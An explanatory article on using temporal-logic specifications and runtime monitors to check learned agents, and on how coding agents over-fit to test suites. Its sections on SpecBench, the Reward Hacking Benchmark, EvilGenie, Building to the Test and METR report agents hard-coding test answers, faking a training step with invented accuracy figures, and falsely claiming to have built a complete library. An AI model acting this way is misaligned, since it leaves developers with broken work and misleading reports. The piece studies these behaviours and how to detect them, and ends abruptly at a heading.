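# Using temporal-logic specifications to check learned agents against over-fitting to test suites

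## What are learned agents, test suites and temporal-logic specifications?

A learned agent is a program that acts over a series of steps and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Developers mostly check such an agent as they check other software, by running it on a test suite (a collection of test cases) and counting how many it passes. They can also specify correct behaviour in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for claims about order and time, such as "no payment before an identity check". A temporal-logic formula applies to every run the agent could produce, including runs nobody thought to test, but showing that the formula holds on all of them is much harder than writing it.

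### Agents, environments and runs

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action. A stochastic policy assigns each possible action a probability and samples one, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Language-model agents commonly use stochastic policies.

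The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, including a starting state; a set of actions; and, for each state s and action a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the possible next states s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any history the model needs. For a customer-support agent, the state might record which tickets are open and whether the customer has passed an identity check, and the probabilities would describe what customers do next. Some researchers do without probabilities. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, treat the environment as an opponent in a two-player game, and a policy wins only if every run it allows satisfies the specification, however the opponent moves.

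A run, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions that one execution produces. To state properties of runs, the specification writer chooses atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "a refund is issued now". A labelling function labels each step with the set of propositions that are true there. Formulas refer only to these labels, so without a proposition about the size of a refund, no formula can limit it.

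### Tests and oracles

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes a test suite as a finite set of finite input-output sequences. The tester feeds in the input and compares the output with the predicted one. This works poorly for an agent that can finish a task in many acceptable ways. The paper also describes a variant in which the suite contains only inputs and a separate test oracle decides whether the resulting behaviour passes. For a support agent, the oracle could be a script that inspects the customer database after the conversation, or a person who reads the transcript.

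An agent over-fits to a test suite when it passes the tests using behavior that fails on other inputs the specification covers. Suppose the customers in all two hundred test tickets write calmly and never use the word "urgent", and the trained policy skips the identity check whenever a message contains that word. The agent passes every test, but in use it pays out money to strangers. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent satisfies the stated criterion, perhaps on every input, without doing what the criterion's author intended. For example, an agent games the requirement that every ticket get a reply if it answers each one with "we have received your message" and does nothing further.

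### Linear temporal logic

The philosopher A. N. Prior developed his "tense logic" in the 1950s, as Astarte recounts in the history *Tense & temporality*. Two decades later, *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) made such a logic a standard tool for checking programs. Until then, verification had mostly treated a program as a function that takes an input, halts and returns a result. An operating system is not supposed to halt, so it has no final result to check. Pnueli proposed that the prevailing notions of correctness reduce to invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout execution, and eventuality, meaning that whenever one situation arises, another is guaranteed to follow. His example of eventuality was an operating system that grants every incoming request.

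The credit to Pnueli needs some qualification, because Burstall had noticed in 1974 that his method of proving programs correct amounted to a simple modal logic (a logic of possibility and necessity). Astarte judges that Kröger's 1975 program logic is probably the earliest tense logic in computing. Pnueli's 1977 system had only two temporal operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always", and he added "next" in 1979.

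Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, combines atomic propositions with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) and with a handful of temporal operators. An LTL formula is true or false at a position i of an infinite run, counting from 0:

| Formula | Reading | Holds at position i exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| p | atomic proposition | the label of step i contains p |
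| X φ | next | φ holds at position i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at some position k ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ holds at every position k ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some k ≥ i, and φ holds at every j with i ≤ j < k |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds at i, or G φ holds at i |

A run satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. The table contains more operators than the logic needs, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. The present counts as part of the future, so F φ is true if φ holds now. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some point, a requirement that "weak until" drops.

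### The support agent

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of attempts to specify and verify the behaviour of language-model agents, give as a typical constraint that authentication must precede data access. A customer-support agent provides a similar case, small enough to work through by hand. It has four atomic propositions, and at most one of them is true at any step:

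- *ticket*: a customer's request arrives
- *verify*: the agent completes an identity check
- *refund*: the agent pays money back
- *reply*: the agent answers the customer

The first requirement on the agent is that no refund comes before an identity check:

**(¬refund) W verify**

This is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. The weak until is the right choice because many tickets involve no refund. A plain until would require an identity check eventually, so an agent that only answered questions about opening hours would violate the rule even though it had no reason to check anyone's identity.

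The second requirement is that the agent eventually answers every ticket:

**G(ticket → F reply)**

This is a liveness property: something good must eventually happen. It has exactly the form of Pnueli's eventualities.

Both formulas have shapes that practitioners often use. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of reusable formulas, lists the first shape as "precedence" and the second as "response". Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, who are behind the catalogue, also checked whether such a short list of shapes is enough. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including communication protocols, avionics and databases. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, their 1999 paper, reports that 92% were instances of their patterns. They did the matching themselves, by hand. The collection predates today's learned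 agents, so the figure shows what engineers wanted from conventional systems.

Now take two runs. After the steps shown, each continues forever with empty steps at which none of the four propositions is true.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, 6, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | ticket | verify | refund | reply | – | – |
| Run B | ticket | refund | verify | reply | ticket | – |

Run A satisfies both formulas. For the safety formula, position 0 holds only a ticket, so *verify* at position 1 comes before any *refund*. This makes the until true, and therefore the weak until, so the refund at position 2 doesn't violate the formula. The liveness formula requires its implication to be true at every position. At position 0 a ticket arrives, and a reply follows at position 3. At every other position the implication is true because *ticket* is false.

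Run B violates both. The until fails because a refund at position 1 comes before the only *verify*, at position 2. The same refund rules out the alternative, that no refund ever happens. Liveness fails because the reply at position 3 answers only the first ticket, and no reply comes at or after position 4, where the second ticket arrives.

The first four steps of run B contain the same events as run A in a different order. After those steps, an oracle that checked only the records (identity confirmed, money returned, customer answered) would pass both runs.

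An observer who has watched run B up to position 4 already knows that the refund rule, a safety formula, is violated, since nothing the agent does later can undo a refund made before the check. The observer can't yet tell whether the second ticket violates the reply rule, because a reply could still come at position 5. Leucker and Schallhart therefore want a monitor, a program that reads a run as it unfolds, to have three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. At that point in run B, their monitor would return "false" for the refund rule and "inconclusive" for the reply rule. On run A, it could return "true" for the refund rule as soon as the identity check succeeds, because no continuation can then violate the formula.

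That last verdict also reveals how little the refund rule requires. If the agent verifies one customer, every later refund is in order as far as the formula goes, including a refund to somebody else. Dwyer and colleagues warn about this: precedence and response properties do not pair events one to one. A single reply can likewise discharge the duty to answer three tickets. An author who wants a check per ticket can take a scoped version from Specification Patterns, which for the support agent becomes

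G((ticket ∧ ¬reply) → ((¬refund) W (verify ∨ reply))).

A refund made between a ticket and the reply to it now needs a fresh identity check. This version still allows the agent to make an unchecked refund just after replying. The simpler formula is enough for most of what follows, as long as the reader remembers what it leaves out.

### Finite runs, probabilities and signals

LTL is defined over infinite runs, but a test ends. LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL and interprets it over finite runs. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits the logic to De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) defines the two logics side by side, and the clauses differ only in that LTLf requires every position to lie before the end of the run. This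 changes the meaning of "G F reply" from replies keep coming forever to the last step is a reply. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) warns that a formula that only infinite runs can violate under LTL may have finite counterexamples under LTLf. The reply rule is such a formula. If a tester cuts run B off at position 4, the open ticket counts as a violation under LTLf, though the agent may only have run out of time. Dantas and colleagues use the finite interpretation for language-model agents, reasoning that an agent's plan is a finite sequence of tool calls.

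Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses bounds on the probability that a run has a property. The formula P≥0.999[(¬refund) W verify] holds in a state of a probabilistic model if runs from that state keep the refund rule with probability at least 0.999. A single run cannot satisfy or violate such a formula. Checking it requires a model in which all choices have probabilities, such as the one produced by letting a fixed policy make the choices in an MDP.

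Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary over real time. VALU3S's *Test oracle observation at runtime* presents it as a language for the timing requirements of systems that combine software with physical machinery. Its operators have time bounds, and checking a run against a formula gives both a true-or-false result and a margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. Suppose a formula requires the sum of refunds to stay at or below 500 euros for the first 24 hours. If the sum peaks at 480, the run satisfies the formula with a margin of 20. If it peaks at 530, the run violates the formula with a margin of −30.

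### One formula, two kinds of claim

Nothing so far settles how anybody comes to know that an agent satisfies its formula. Write φ for the refund rule. A tester who runs the agent on two hundred tickets and evaluates φ on each result has established

r ⊨ φ for every run r in the test set.

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Somebody who proves φ about a model M of the agent and its surroundings has established

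r ⊨ φ for every run r of M.

The formula is the same in both lines, but in the first it serves as a test oracle. Leucker and Schallhart draw much the same distinction, describing the checking of observed runs against a formula as essentially oracle-based testing, whereas model checking examines all executions of a given system. The formula may well be a better oracle than a script written for each test, because it applies unchanged to any new ticket and catches the wrong order of events in run B. But it cannot catch a failure that never occurs during the tests. An agent that skips the identity check for "urgent" messages still gets two hundred verdicts of "true" if the suite contains no such messages.

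A proof must also cover the urgent messages if the model contains them. Pnueli sketched how an algorithm can decide whether an eventuality holds in a system with finitely many states. To check the reply rule, the algorithm builds the graph of all states, deletes every state in which the agent replies, and looks for an endless execution that begins at a state where a ticket arrives. If no such execution exists, the agent answers every ticket in every run of the model. Otherwise, the execution is a counterexample, found without a tester having to guess the input that leads to it.

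However, the proof applies only to M, so it can miss failures that depend on facts left out of M. As Leucker and Schallhart note, a model-checking verdict often refers to a model of the real system, and the implementation may behave slightly differently. If the modeller left the wording of messages out of the state and assumed that the agent treats all tickets like the calm ones, the proof succeeds even though the real agent still pays strangers. Tests run the real agent, so they can catch this failure, but only if someone tries an input that triggers it.

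Some developers leave a monitor attached to the agent after release, which Leucker and Schallhart liken to "testing forever". The monitor checks every run that occurs, without needing a model or a guess about inputs. But it detects an unverified refund only when the agent makes it, which is too late to stop the payment unless the monitor can also block the action.

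## How do learned agents over-fit to finite test suites?

The support agent that skips the identity check for "urgent" messages is a made-up example. The best evidence that real agents do comparable things comes from agents that write software, because developers often let them run the tests as they work and revise the code until it passes. What over-fits in studies of these agents is usually the program the agent writes, not the agent's own policy. But revising a program this way resembles training a policy, because in both cases a process keeps changing a candidate until it passes a finite list of checks, and behaviour outside the list has no effect on which candidate is kept.

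Over-fitting to test suites is older than language models. *Automatic Programming* (2024), a paper on machine-written code, notes that researchers in program repair (software that fixes bugs in other software) have studied it at length, and treats any suite of inputs and expected outputs as an incomplete specification. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) recounts that GenProg, an early repair system, was once given the task of sorting a list and produced code that returned an empty list, because the checker looked only at whether the output was in order. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger in systems that use language models to fix reported bugs. Bug reports rarely come with runnable tests, so some of these systems generate their own from the report, and those tests may be wrong.

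### Honest failure, hard-coding and interference

A program that passes its visible tests can still be wrong for different reasons. In an honest failure to generalise, the agent tries to solve the whole problem, but its solution works only on cases that resemble the tests. For example, someone who writes a calendar program from examples without a leap year may well forget leap years. In hard-coding, the agent writes the expected answers to the visible cases into the program, or has the program look them up, leaving no solution that could generalise. In interference with the checker, the agent alters or bypasses whatever produces the verdict, so a pass no longer depends on the quality of the work.

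Hard-coding, honest failure and interference call for different remedies. New test inputs will usually expose hard-coding at once, but they expose an honest failure only if somebody chooses the right ones. They don't help against interference unless the developer also runs the checker where the agent cannot reach it. A more capable model will probably make fewer honest mistakes, but it won't necessarily game its tests less.

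### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) tries to measure how far a visible test score overstates what an agent has built. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a suite of visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. A second suite stays hidden until the end. On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests.

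The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a SQL database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might do all of this in a single query. The specification requires the combinations too, and a reference program for each task passes both suites, so a perfect score is possible. If s_val(c) is the share of visible tests that a program c passes, and s_test(c) the share of held-out tests, the measure is

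Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c).

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several different models) under three search methods that repeatedly asked for a better version. Visible scores came close to the maximum for strong and weak models alike, but held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code's held-out score was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score under each search method.

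Large tasks produced the largest gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

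One run on the C compiler task came close to that extreme by hard-coding. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" computes a fingerprint of its input, finds the matching entry and emits code that prints the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search loop ranked candidates by visible score, so the table ranked above the real compiler. I think this is the most instructive detail in the paper, because it means that a loop that selects on visible tests will favor hard-coded programs even if the agent writes them only occasionally.

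The gap persisted as the search loops ran longer, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. In an earlier study that the paper reprints, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up code for graphics processors. They compared the share of tasks where the agent improved its public score with the share where performance improved in realistic use. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after a hundred.

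### Does the gap measure gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the measurement. They read a positive Δ as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests, but the paper's data support a weaker claim.

The held-out tests are also harder than the visible ones. To answer a query that joins, groups and filters, a database needs a common internal record of which columns exist and where they came from. A programmer of limited ability, working in good faith, could get each feature right and still fail to build that record. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Inability would produce this correlation, but so could gaming, since an agent that cannot solve a task has more reason to look for a way around it.

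Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. One such program, a SQL database, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

They also added combined tests to the visible suite. This should have closed the gap if agents were merely neglecting behavior that the visible tests didn't check. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. It grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. The researchers conclude that some combinations are difficult to implement.

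A gap can also appear when nobody has optimised for the visible tests. In a separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the developers had used a different test collection. When Zhao and colleagues ran this compiler on their SpecBench task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This 14.5-point gap cannot come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. The project's own test collection had contained only valid programs, so it is fair to say that the compiler over-fitted to that collection.

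A small gap can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero and the held-out suite is itself finite, as acknowledged in the paper. I think Δ is a good measure of how much the visible score overstates how well the program works, which is over-fitting in the sense used here, but a poor measure of what the agent was trying to do. A developer can decide whether to ship the program without knowing what the agent was trying to do, but needs to know it to decide whether the agent can be left alone with its own tests.

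### Looking for the exploits themselves

One can find out what an agent was doing by inspecting its actions and code rather than comparing scores. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and training a model on it, or finding the cause of a fault in a large log. Every job had an honest solution, but also shortcuts. The benchmark records every command and file access, and fixed rules sort any exploits into six categories, including hard-coding answers to visible checks and tampering with the evaluation. Correctness is scored separately, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, the rules had been right about 47, and they had missed no exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

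Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common category, skipping or faking a required earlier step, accounted for 31% of exploits. In one run, the agent was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. "No evaluation report before training" is a precedence rule with the same form as the refund rule, so a temporal formula could in principle catch this exploit, provided that the proposition for "training" is true only when training happens, not whenever a file with the right name appears.

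The benchmark also offers some evidence on why agents exploit. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. Thaman cautions that reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the whole later training process differed. The same concern arises when a formal program verifier provides the reward.

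Thaman also made the jobs harder without changing the available shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. For the two Claude 4.5 models, it rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither increase was significant on its own. If agents game more when honest work is harder, inability and gaming are not fully separate causes of the gap in SpecBench, and a larger gap on larger tasks may reflect more of both.

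Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting file access, protecting the evaluation files and verifying intermediate steps, among other measures. The success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Newer models have since succeeded those in the comparison, so the individual rates are dated. Thaman also did not study whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

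EvilGenie focuses on programming puzzles. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from an existing benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and put the test cases and the testing script in a folder the agent could read and edit. They held back a random 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem. The held-back cases come from the same pool as the visible ones, so they are not systematically harder, and failing them is better evidence of memorisation than failing SpecBench's combined tests.

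Gabor and colleagues found that hard-coding was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests, with one case from Codex, three from Claude Code and none from Google's Gemini CLI. The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On those, Codex hard-coded four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems is a very small sample, but more frequent hard-coding is plausible there because an honest solution to some of them has almost no chance of passing.

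Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to about a fifth of the sound problems. For example, a program might search exhaustively on small inputs but return 0 on all large ones because 0 is usually correct. This falls between an honest failure and hard-coding, and one could reasonably regard it as a best effort. The researchers classify it as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

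Held-out tests were an imperfect detector even in this favourable setting. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, seven were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other heuristic solutions also passed every held-out test. Language models that read the code did better on the sound problems. GPT-5, used as a judge, wrongly flagged one program and missed none that the authors know of, although they did not read every program it cleared.

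In *BAITBENCH* (2026), the agent can read the correct answers to a public test set, but its instructions forbid using them except through the official evaluator. An agent that uses them directly has broken a rule, whether or not it could have done the task honestly.

### When the tests are fair and the agent can't read them

Over-fitting may persist even when the tests are correct and the agent never sees their source code. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined such a case at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. They gave two coding agents a working table component, written for one web framework, and asked for a reusable library that reproduces its behaviour in another. A suite of 222 tests compared the library's behaviour with the component's. In some runs the agent could run the suite while working, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

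Tests of this kind need a demonstration page that displays the table, and in a proper solution that page uses the library. Ma and colleagues checked whether the page used the library for four parts of the table, including sorting and column resizing. They counted a part as missing if the library didn't implement it, or implemented it in code that the page never called. Each cell below lists three runs.

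| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Claude Opus 4.7: parts missing | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: parts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with a warning that the tests are not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

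Agents without access to the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries, while agents with access scored almost perfectly. In seven of twelve runs, they did so by writing at least part of the behaviour into the demonstration page. The GPT-5.5 run that passed only 161 tests had access but never ran them, and it delivered a genuine library. To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled library functions and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. Disabling the resizing code in a Claude library that the page did use caused 12 of the 29 tests to fail.

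This failure differs from the lookup table because the page really does behave correctly and might well pass new tests. The agent neglected an explicit instruction to build reusable parts, and no test of the page can detect that. Similarly, the refund formula does not check amounts. Ma and colleagues do not regard the behaviour as cheating, and they leave open whether it reflects poor integrity or poor competence. One agent committed to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests poor integrity. But several agents claimed at the end to have built a complete library when they had not, which may mean that they did not notice the omission. The experiment shows that this can happen, but with one task and 18 runs it gives little evidence of how often.

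### How the scoring of cheating changes a result

An evaluator that finds cheating must still decide how to score the cheated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up.

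METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of more than twenty for the same model behaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but a different rule could easily reverse that ranking.

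METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Marking cheating as failure is the sensible default for judging whether a model did the task as asked, but it can overstate or understate the model's ability. Cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success, while a model that cheated on a task it could have solved without cheating would get no credit for that ability.

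## What can a finite set of runs show about a safety or liveness property?

Held-out tests and stricter scoring make a pass more informative, but a test suite still contains finitely many runs, each of finite length. What can be learned from them depends on the kind of property. An unverified refund violates a safety property as soon as it happens, so a finite run is enough to reveal it. A missing reply doesn't establish that a liveness property was violated, because the reply might still come after the run ends.

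### Bad prefixes

The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs, and an agent has the property when P contains every run the agent can produce. If a run stops, they make it infinite by repeating its last state. Write uw for the run that begins with the finite run u and continues with w. A finite run u is a bad prefix for P if uw lies outside P for every continuation w. Then

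- P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a bad prefix
- P is a liveness property if no finite run is a bad prefix, so that every u has some continuation w with uw in P.

The refund rule, (¬refund) W verify, is a safety property. Any run that violates it contains a refund with no identity check before it, and the part of the run up to and including that refund is a bad prefix. The reply rule, G(ticket → F reply), is a liveness property because any finite run, however many tickets the agent has ignored in it, can be extended to satisfy the rule by adding one reply followed by empty steps forever.

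Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody can prove such definitions correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not precise notions. But they argue that liveness could not be defined more broadly. If no continuation of some finite run could satisfy P, that run would be a bad thing that P forbids, and P would be partly a safety property.

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, an agent can violate the plain until formula (¬refund) U verify by issuing a refund before it verifies, which produces a bad prefix. It can also violate the formula by never doing either, which produces no bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

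Their proof uses topology, but the argument is short in terms of prefixes. Let P̄ be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. This set contains P. It is also a safety property, because a run outside P̄ has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every other run with that beginning is outside P̄ too. Now let L consist of P together with all runs outside P̄. The runs added to P all lie outside P̄, so

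P̄ ∩ L = P.

It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite run u has a continuation in L. If u has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, then every run beginning with u lies outside P̄ and is therefore in L. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) re-proves the theorem in a form that a computer has checked line by line.

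For (¬refund) U verify, the safety part P̄ is the refund rule with weak until, (¬refund) W verify, and the liveness part L is F(refund ∨ verify), "eventually there is a refund or a check". A test can reveal only violations of P̄.

### What one run can settle

A claim that an agent satisfies a safety property covers all the agent's runs, so a single bad prefix refutes it, but no number of good runs proves it. Finite runs can neither prove nor refute a claim that an agent satisfies a liveness property.

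A finite run can still show a liveness violation when the tester knows more than the run contains. If the agent has shut down for good, the rest of the run is known, so a ticket left open is a violation. Similarly, when a finite-state system returns to exactly the same state, it can repeat the same loop forever, and some model-checking algorithms use this to find liveness violations in finite runs. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that someone who only observes a system can seldom do the same, because the observed state usually contains only a few variables of interest. The support agent's log records four propositions, but the agent's next action may depend on the whole conversation.

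The specification should include liveness requirements even though tests can't refute them. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. For example, a support agent that ignores all its tickets never breaks the refund rule.

### Deadlines

A more useful remedy is to add a deadline. Let F≤10 reply mean that a reply comes now or within the next ten steps, which is short for reply ∨ X reply ∨ XX reply and so on, up to ten nexts. The rule

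G(ticket → F≤10 reply)

is a safety property. A ticket followed by ten steps without a reply is a bad prefix, so a tester can refute the rule with a run of eleven steps. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* treats deadlines as what people usually want anyway, on the grounds that "eventually" is not very useful to someone who needs a result within two seconds.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that a bounded response property behaves much like a safety property under the assumption that time keeps advancing. If the test harness counts a step only when the agent acts, an agent that hangs never misses its deadline, so the harness has to count with a clock that the agent cannot stop.

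The deadline also changes the requirement. Any run that meets it satisfies the original reply rule, but an agent that always answers on the eleventh step now fails, just like one that never answers. Raising the limit doesn't always fix this. Suppose the agent waits for a supervisor's approval, which always arrives but can take any number of steps. The agent answers every ticket, but for any fixed deadline it will be late on some runs. A missed deadline therefore doesn't show that the agent violates the reply rule, and whoever sets the deadline has to justify choosing ten steps.

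Finite runs cannot settle some timing requirements, even with a deadline. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends the decomposition theorem from yes-or-no properties to properties with numerical values. In its response-time example, the safety part requires the longest response time to stay within a bound, and the liveness part concerns the average. One reply slower than the bound shows a violation. No finite number of replies determines the average over an endless run, because later replies can still change it.

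### Monitors with three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues define the three-valued monitor described earlier to return "false" as soon as the run u observed so far is a bad prefix for the formula φ, and "true" as soon as u is a good prefix, meaning that every continuation of u satisfies φ.

A program can build this monitor from the formula. It first translates φ and ¬φ into automata, each of which accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy its formula. It then marks every state from which the automaton can still accept some continuation. If u cannot lead the automaton for φ to a marked state, no continuation of u satisfies φ, and the verdict is "false". If u cannot lead the automaton for ¬φ to a marked state, every continuation satisfies φ, and the verdict is "true". In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. When Bauer and colleagues tried the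 method on formulas from Dwyer and colleagues' collection, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

For the support agent, the possible verdicts are as follows.

| Requirement | Can a finite run earn "false"? | Can a finite run earn "true"? |
|---|---|---|
| (¬refund) W verify | Yes, by a refund before any check | Yes, by a check before any refund |
| (¬refund) U verify | Yes, by a refund before any check | Yes, by a check before any refund |
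| G ¬refund | Yes, by any refund | No |
| F reply | No | Yes, by any reply |
| G(ticket → F≤10 reply) | Yes, by a late reply | No |
| G(ticket → F reply) | No | No |
| G F reply | No | No |

The rows for weak until and until are identical, and so are their monitors, but the formulas differ on agents that never check anyone. The difference is a liveness requirement, so no finite run can show it.

The last formula, G F reply, requires the agent to reply infinitely often. After any finite run, the agent might keep replying forever or never reply again, so the monitor returns "inconclusive" at every step. Bauer and colleagues call a finite run "ugly" when no further observation can lead to a verdict, and for G F reply even the empty run is ugly. The empty run is also ugly for the reply rule, because a new ticket can always arrive and go unanswered.

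This is common. Dwyer and colleagues' collection contained 97 usable LTL formulas, and the monitor for 43 of them (44 in another passage of the paper) was a single state that always returns "inconclusive". By either count, this kind of runtime monitoring is useless for more than two fifths of the formulas.

A long stretch of "inconclusive" verdicts is not necessarily good news, because what an endless stretch would mean depends on the property. For a safety property it would mean success, since a run that never produces a bad prefix satisfies the property. For the until formula it would mean failure. Bauer and colleagues also give a formula, ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, for which either outcome is possible. The monitor returns "inconclusive" forever both on a run where only p ever holds and holds forever, which satisfies the formula, and on a run where only q does, which violates it.

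Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* makes the middle verdict more informative by splitting it into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied". For the reply rule, a support agent's verdict would be "possibly violated" while a ticket is open and "possibly satisfied" once the agent has answered. This helps whoever is on duty, but the verdict changes with every new ticket and proves nothing about the rest of the run.

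Developers who monitor each requirement separately can lose verdicts. Suppose one manager demands that the agent reply infinitely often, and another that it eventually stop replying for good. No finite run can refute either demand, so separate monitors would stay at "inconclusive" forever. But no agent can meet both, so a monitor for the conjunction would return "false" before the first step. Amjad and colleagues describe the same effect for "or", noting that the formula F a ∨ F ¬a is true before anything happens, though each half is undecided. They conclude that "inconclusive" is better understood as the absence of a truth value than as a third one. The effect extends to safety properties, because a second theorem of Alpern and Schneider shows that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that there are at least two states. Even the refund rule could therefore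 be written as two requirements that no test can refute separately.

### A policy that passes every test

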